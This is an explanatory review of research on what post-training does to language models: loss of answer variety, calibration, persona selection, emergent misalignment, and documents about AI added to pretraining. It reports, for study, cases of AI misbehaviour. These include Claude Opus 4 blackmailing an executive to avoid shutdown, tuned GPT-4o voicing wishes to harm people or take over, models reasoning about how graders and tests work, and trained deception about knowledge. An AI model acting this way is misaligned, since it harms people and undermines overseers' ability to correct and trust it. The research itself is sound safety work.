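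Better evidence comes from answers the models wrote before any recovery training. After 1,314 updates, steerability on multiple-choice questions was 0.7%. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for the opposing side, the responses still leaned towards it, averaging 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average was 6.28 before those updates, so the model had got worse at this, but it could still argue for a view it almost never chose from a list.

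The format of the prompt can also hide an ability in reading tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using information the user supplied when the prompt was in the chat template. If the same weights do better without the template, tuning can't have erased the ability to read a passage.

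Someone who can only write prompts may be no more able to use a hidden ability than an erased one. The difference matters more to a developer, who can restore a hidden ability with a little training, and to anyone who uses failed prompts as evidence of what a model can't do. It also matters for behaviour that a developer wanted to suppress. Arora and colleagues brought such behaviour back with examples alone, while 32 examples with flipped labels weren't enough to make Flan-PaLM reverse its labels. The two studies used different models and looked at different kinds of behaviour, so we can't tell from them how many examples it takes to overcome a given amount of tuning.

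## What preference training does to the variety and confidence of answers

Many prompts leave a model room for choice without asking it to depart from its defaults. A request for a joke about coffee has thousands of acceptable answers, and a model that tells the same joke every time has still followed the instruction. Variety is how many different acceptable answers a model gives when the same prompt is repeated. Calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Both variety and calibration depend on how the model spreads probability over possible answers, which post-training changes.

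*Training language models for controlled stochasticity* gives examples of low variety. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma 3's answers to a request for a city. These figures don't show how post-training affected variety, because there is no comparison with base models.

### How much variety each stage removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised tuning with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and measured how much the summaries of one post differed in wording and in meaning. By both measures, variety was much lower after RLHF. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

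They repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of base models. In the largest, with 6.7 billion weights, the wording score fell from 0.79 after supervised tuning to 0.07 after RLHF, and the meaning score fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Sixteen identical copies of a summary would score about 0.06 for wording, so the RLHF model was writing nearly the same summary of a post every time. But its summaries of different posts varied as much as the supervised model's.

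The RLHF models also wrote better summaries than the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the training hadn't included. In a separate test of instruction following, RLHF's advantage was largest on unfamiliar requests with several steps. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the models in that test, perhaps because their measures of variety work best on short texts.

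Later work found that supervised tuning can remove at least as much variety as preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Tulu 3 models, which start from Llama 3.1 70B and include a version from each stage of training. The variety of the models' poems, out of a maximum of 100%, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

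*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three kinds of Olmo 3 7B model across 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The Think model reasons before it answers, the Instruct model answers directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

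| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training data. Two models wrote all of Think's supervised examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. But the data isn't the only difference, because Instruct's supervised tuning began from the Think model, which had already lost variety. The comparison still shows that a DPO stage can remove a lot of variety or very little, depending on how much remains when it starts.

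On story prompts, Think's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety of its answers.

Nor does supervised tuning always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the human texts or other data they are supposed to match, and that tuning can bring them closer to the target from either side. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's concentration on a few answers.)

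### Why the answers narrow

#### Small differences in reward

RLHF can turn a slight preference among labellers into near certainty in the model's answers. The formula for RLHF's optimum predicts this effect, and experiments by Dierking and colleagues confirmed it.

Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties made the summaries less varied and generally worse. The formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve variety, since with a very strong penalty the optimum is almost the same as the starting model. Something about how training searched for the optimum must therefore have reduced the variety, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

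Another of their comparisons suggests that the reward model isn't solely responsible. They used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, with no further training. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's ordinary output.

#### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less familiar response is just as good. They measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives the response, and write the reward as

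$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta} + \Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\log \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) + c(x),$$

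where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

Equally good answers differ only in the middle term, so training raises their starting probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is greater than 1. If a model starts out telling three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, an exponent of 5 changes those shares to 92%, 7% and 1%.

This could also make different companies' models resemble one another. Two models that start with those shares would tell the same joke 38% of the time before training and 85% of the time after it. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, found that tuned models' outputs are highly similar across many model families and sizes, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Companies that pretrain on much the same web text would probably get models whose most likely answers are similar, and sharpening would make the overlap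 more obvious. Training models on one another's outputs could have the same effect, so similarity between companies' models isn't strong evidence for any one cause.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people prefer typical responses, using 6,874 pairs that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. When the difference in typicality rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, a response's chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, some of them labeled by AI models, the preferred response was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time.

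Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more typical and more helpful, and people would then prefer it for its clarity. $\alpha$ probably includes some of this preference for clarity.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6, but they fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting 0.6 into the formula gives an exponent of 7, but the corrected exponent for a 100-token response is only 1.06. The preference for typical text could still matter a lot when answers are very short or the penalty is very weak, but these data don't show that it explains most of the lost variety in poems and stories.

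#### The chat template

Karouzos et al. and Zhang et al. both cite Yun et al. (2025), who attribute part of the loss of variety to the chat template. This is plausible because tuned models learn their response patterns in that format, and the template can trigger them.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows such a switch for a different habit, disclaiming feelings or abilities. Across eight pairs of small models, the tuned models did this in 53% of their answers to questions about themselves with the template and 36% without it, compared with 12% for the base models. Removing the template therefore undid less than half of the increase. If variety behaves similarly, removing the template would restore some of it, but Maczan didn't measure variety.

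### Asking for several answers at once

If post-training only changes which answer a model gives first, a different prompt should still be able to elicit the others. Zhang and colleagues use a method called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each. They reason that the most typical reply is then a varied set of jokes, so a preference for typical replies no longer reduces the variety.

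With the method, the variety of the Tulu model's poems stayed at around 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% when the model wrote one poem at a time. The base model's variety was 45.4%, so the method kept about two thirds of it. Full recovery may not be desirable, since some of a base model's variety comes from rambling and mistakes.

Much of the improvement can come from just asking for a list, because the model's earlier answers are then in its context and it can avoid repeating them. Human raters scored the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

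| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list accounts for nearly all the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities added more than the list did.

A further test asked for the names of US states. When answers were sampled one at a time, most named one of a few states, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). The model therefore still has information about the wider distribution, but it hasn't necessarily kept the base model's response probabilities, because a model that knows which states are large and famous could write similar numbers.

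*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when all the options should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls to tuned models produced the same one. For some prompts, the gap between the top two scores was over 14 nats, which makes the top option more than a million times as likely as the second. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, to 2 would still leave the top option about 1,100 times as likely.

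A program can sometimes turn a description of the odds into random choices. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that better prompt wording alone didn't reliably correct models' biased coin flips. The researchers then had models accept or reject proposed flips so that the accepted ones would match the requested odds. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the measured bias from 19.8 to 6.1.

So verbalized sampling is good evidence that post-training makes many acceptable answers less common without removing the model's ability to produce them, but weaker evidence that the original distribution is intact.

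### Confidence

Pretraining gives a model a direct incentive to be calibrated. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. A reward for correct answers creates a different incentive. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence makes one of them 70% likely. A model that samples them in proportion is right 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), while a model that always gives the likelier one is right 70% of the time. Training for reward therefore favours certainty about what to write, even when the evidence is uncertain.

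The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely before post-training and significantly less well afterwards. OpenAI measured all of post-training together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

A model can also state its confidence in words, and the number it states needn't match the probability it assigns to the token it writes. *Are language models good at making predictions* asked GPT-4 to forecast real events. About 35–40% of the events it gave a 20% chance happened, as did about 60–75% of those it gave an 80% chance. GPT-4 was overconfident in words too, but without a base model for comparison we can't tell whether post-training was the cause. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its errors are weak evidence of how well current models forecast.

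For models that reason before answering, the probability of the final letter is even less informative. Once a model has written an argument for option B, it will give B a very high probability whether or not the argument is sound. One can instead estimate confidence by asking the question many times and counting the answers, but this only works if the answers vary enough to show uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer. The models tended to repeat the same misconception.

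### Predicting what people do

A model that puts too much of its probability on a few answers may also be bad at predicting people, because people don't all do the same thing. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The games involved dividing money, judging a seller's claims, agreeing on a price, or choosing whether to cooperate. Each model read the game so far, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to a choice, such as "accept", with what the person did.

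They counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation with human choices, leaving out pairs where the measurement was unreliable.

| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

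The chat template explains little of this. Base models won about five times as often as tuned ones, whether both were given plain text or both were given the template. Explicitly asking the tuned models to predict what a human would do didn't help them.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuned models are better at predicting what people ought to do than what they actually do. Preference training rewards responses that raters approve of, and few raters would approve of bluffing or revenge. In one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices in those games were also fairly close to it.

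But a Nash equilibrium isn't the same as behaviour that raters approve of. For example, the equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other, while raters would presumably prefer cooperation. The results for one-shot games could therefore come from better use of textbook game theory, which is about how a rational player ought to act.

Another explanation is that tuned models make worse use of the history in the prompt. In three of the four families of repeated games, the tuned models were ahead in the first round and behind from the second onward. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar weakness when tuned models had to predict a person's answers from that person's earlier ones. Both explanations could be right, and these experiments don't separate them. Either way, researchers who simulate people can't infer from a tuned model's success on one-shot choices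 that it will predict behaviour over many rounds.

### When one answer is enough

Developers often want a narrow default. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine or the sum of a column of figures wants the right answer every time, and variety in the wrong answers has no value. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, to separate its loss from the loss of variety among wrong answers. Correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, 57–64% in mathematics and 83% in tests of precise constraints.

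Even when correct answers become more alike, most users lose little. On school mathematics, Think got 93% right on the first try and the base model 56%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, which still left Think well ahead. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but got only 50–61% right.

In creative work, each user may get a better result while the results as a whole become more alike. On story prompts, an AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of their stories contained as much variety as about 2.6 completely different ones, down from 6.9. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.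 A publisher who receives hundreds of stories would probably notice the similarity, which someone who asks for one story can't see.

On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. A model whose answers vary little on such questions could give millions of people the same view where reasonable people disagree. The measure compares the overall meaning of texts, so it can't show which views disappeared. Think's answers still contradicted one another fairly often.

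Low variety also matters when a model produces training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then trained small models on solutions to them. The small models scored 32.8% on average before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% when the larger models had written the problems one at a time, and rose to 37.5% with the best version of verbalized sampling.

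Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that favour good but rare responses when choosing preference pairs, or that reward novelty alongside usefulness. A developer who wants one dependable answer to a medical question but many different plots for a novel would have to apply these methods only to some kinds of prompt.

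## How pretraining's picture of AI assistants survives later training

When a prompt leaves room for choice, a model's answer also depends on which kind of speaker it imitates. Its pretraining text contains replies from doctors, internet trolls, novelists and fictional robots, who would each answer the same question differently. Several researchers argue that post-training makes a helpful AI assistant the default speaker. That assistant also has the other traits that pretraining associated with speakers like it.

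### The assistant as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an early version of this account. It considers a base model inside a chat program that puts a hidden script before the user's words. The script describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is what that character would say next. If the conversation starts to resemble another familiar story, the character can change. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. The rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself are both stock characters in fiction.

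The model doesn't have to commit to one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot has to "think of" an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. The chatbot likewise maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. On this view, the chatbot is "role-play all the way down", so a user who coaxes it into being abusive hasn't exposed its true self.

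Shanahan and colleagues focused on base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah extend the idea to post-training in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the idea to earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, or personas, and each post-training example is evidence about which one the assistant is. The update works like the one for task priors, with characters in place of tasks and training examples in place of demonstrations.

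The account predicts that training on one trait will also strengthen traits that tend to go with it. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also answer that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century.

Marks and colleagues also point to behaviors that developers had no obvious reason to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal in stories of AI takeover. The second case is weaker evidence about the assistant's character, because the researchers' words already implied a secret goal and the model only had to supply a plausible one.

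The account is compatible with a model learning new abilities in post-training. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training had to teach it. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much the assistant's character explains its behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to give users insecure code and found that its answers to unrelated questions changed too. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The persona account explains why the educational framing mattered, because someone who supplies flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, while someone who slips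 it into a customer's program probably isn't.

Such tuning also doesn't seem to cause misalignment by wearing away a model's safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Several kinds of bad advice had this effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

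To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad tuning. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. In pretraining text, the strongest of these was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the tuned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features were active on sarcasm.

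However, the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it was unlikely to find anything that had no counterpart there. The toxic feature also explains only part of the behavior. Strengthening it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any tuned model.

Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the model probably wasn't copying malice from its training data. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

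The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on 120 examples of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. This fits the idea that the model had switched characters, though any shallow change might be as easy to undo.

#### Whether the explanation came too easily

A critic commenting on *The persona selection model* objected that the account would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if the tuned model had stayed friendly, the account's defenders could have said that it had taken on the character of a careless programmer. The critic wanted predictions made in advance. One of the post's writers replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that the opposite of the bird-name result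 would be much harder to explain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of programmers are careless, 0.1% are malicious and the rest are careful. Careful programmers write a given kind of flaw 1% of the time, careless ones 20% and malicious ones 50%. After one flawed program, the probability that the programmer is malicious is 1.7%. After ten in a row, it is 99%. With many examples, the rarity of malicious programmers hardly matters, and the conclusion depends on whether the flaws look more like malice or carelessness.

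The same arithmetic is a problem for the account, because it implies that the roughly 6,000 examples Betley and colleagues used should have made the model malicious almost all the time. In the same exchange, the post's writer describes broadly malicious behaviour in these models as quite rare, though more common than before tuning. Either the selected character is malicious only in some situations, or training shifts a model far less than updating by Bayes' rule would.

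#### Traits that form early

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when such characters first appear. They had Olmo 3 7B write as a character with a certain trait, such as being evil or sycophantic, and then as a character without it. The trait's persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding a vector from early in pretraining to the finished assistant's activations also made the trait stronger. DPO did the most to weaken the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and the later reinforcement learning did little.

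The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction). As with function vectors, the experiment shows that a tuned model can still respond to a direction from pretraining, but not how much the model relies on that direction when nobody adds it.

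### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

If a model learns its characters in pretraining, changing the pretraining text about AI should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's.

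The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining text | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
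| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, which extended to questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence that stories of bad AI make a model bad is weaker. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so a model that scores 51% may have no preference. The filtered model provides better evidence, because it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the usual discussion of AI.

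Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The favourable picture of AI therefore survived post-training. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, so the unfavourable picture didn't survive in the same way. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

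This post-training was a weak test of whether the pretraining effect lasts. Its safety data was mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and seeking power. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training, which directly addressed the tested values, almost completely changed a model's defaults.

The model's picture of AI didn't have to form early in training, either. When the synthetic documents appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat the training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

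### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether these effects survive in a more capable model that reasons before it answers. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 340 million tokens. A second copy got the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third got none. All three then went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

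On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had. The harm from the documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear during reasoning training.

This order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including one for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same on five. Of the other two, the good-AI model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without extra documents. On tests where models acted as agents, for example by trying to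 solve impossible coding tasks without cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies' results are more alike than their headline findings. Both found an effect on two-option questions close to the documents' content, the only kind Tice and colleagues used in their main experiments. In both, a model trained on documents about misbehaving AI sometimes behaved better than one trained on no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. A simple version of persona selection predicts that the model would behave worse, because stories about bad AI should be evidence for a bad assistant.

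The experiments differ on whether the good effect lasts. The amount of text probably isn't the whole reason, because Tice and colleagues got a lasting effect from about 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training. OpenAI also used a larger model, included reinforcement learning in post-training, and ran broader tests. We can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered most.

#### Attaching a description to the assistant

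Another possibility is that the documents described AI systems in general, and the model didn't connect them with its own role. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained models on material about a desired persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of whether they followed a set of principles, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the eventual gap appeared only after post-training that tied the persona to the assistant.

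Anthropic also reported better results in 2026 with documents specifically about Claude. It used Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and stories about admirable AIs. Training on these texts improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like them. Another kind of training reduced misbehaviour in the scenarios Anthropic was measuring but not in tests it had held back. These results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's, though the companies used different models, documents and tests.

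Anthropic has also blamed fiction for some of Claude's worst behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 found evidence of an affair in the email of a fictional executive who was about to shut it down, and wrote the executive a blackmail message. Anthropic researchers quoted in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* say that in dilemmas post-training didn't cover, a model "tends to revert to the pretraining prior in terms of behavior". Tice and colleagues' filtering result makes this plausible, but OpenAI's blackmail test doesn't fit it well, since the model trained on extra stories about bad AI did no worse than the one that wasn't.

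### Conduct that no character explains

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour even when a network has no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go this way. Such training can also teach something nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right.

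Language models have characters to draw on, and Marks and colleagues expect training to adapt them, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But they think this could become less true as models get more reinforcement learning. Their account didn't seem to them to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, though they didn't measure this.

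Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) provide the main evidence for the other reading in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone will test, grade or oversee a response, instead of about the task itself. They found that it increased during part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, the reasoning could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model was treating its situation as training or as a test. A model might correctly identify a safety test and still wrongly conclude that following a dangerous instruction would earn the reward.

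*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* informally suggests in its discussion that a model trained for a long time on tasks that reward the right outcome will reason about the grader whenever doing so would have helped on those tasks. This explanation doesn't involve characters, and it accounts for the timing better than the persona view does, because the habit of reasoning about the grader grew during reinforcement learning. But pretraining text also contains many students who wonder what the examiner wants, so reinforcement learning could have strengthened a familiar character instead of creating something new. Later safety training may also reduce the habit or hide it. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than checkpoints from its earlier reinforcement learning, probably because of the safety training in between.

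Post-training can also change what a model writes outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would pose a probability puzzle, which Claude tends to prefer, if the coin landed heads, and make a harmful request if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In repeated versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A model that only predicted text, treating the assistant as one character in it, would not be expected to favour heads. Marks and colleagues think the assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself may have acquired the preference.

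The two readings may also differ less than they seem to. In the discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter describes a forecast in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the assistant, for instance by loosening what counts as honest, until it no longer resembles any character from pretraining. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* likewise accepts that persona selection works for traits such as helpfulness, but argues that it is an incomplete account of current models and will be for future ones.

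Marks and colleagues give an example of how a model could deceive people without playing a deceptive character. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch, for that subject alone, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers honestly. Either way, the user gets the same false impression. One commenter suggests training a detector on the internal activity of a lying assistant and checking whether it also responds when the model switches characters. If the detector doesn't respond, a developer who monitors only the assistant's honesty would miss the second kind of deception.
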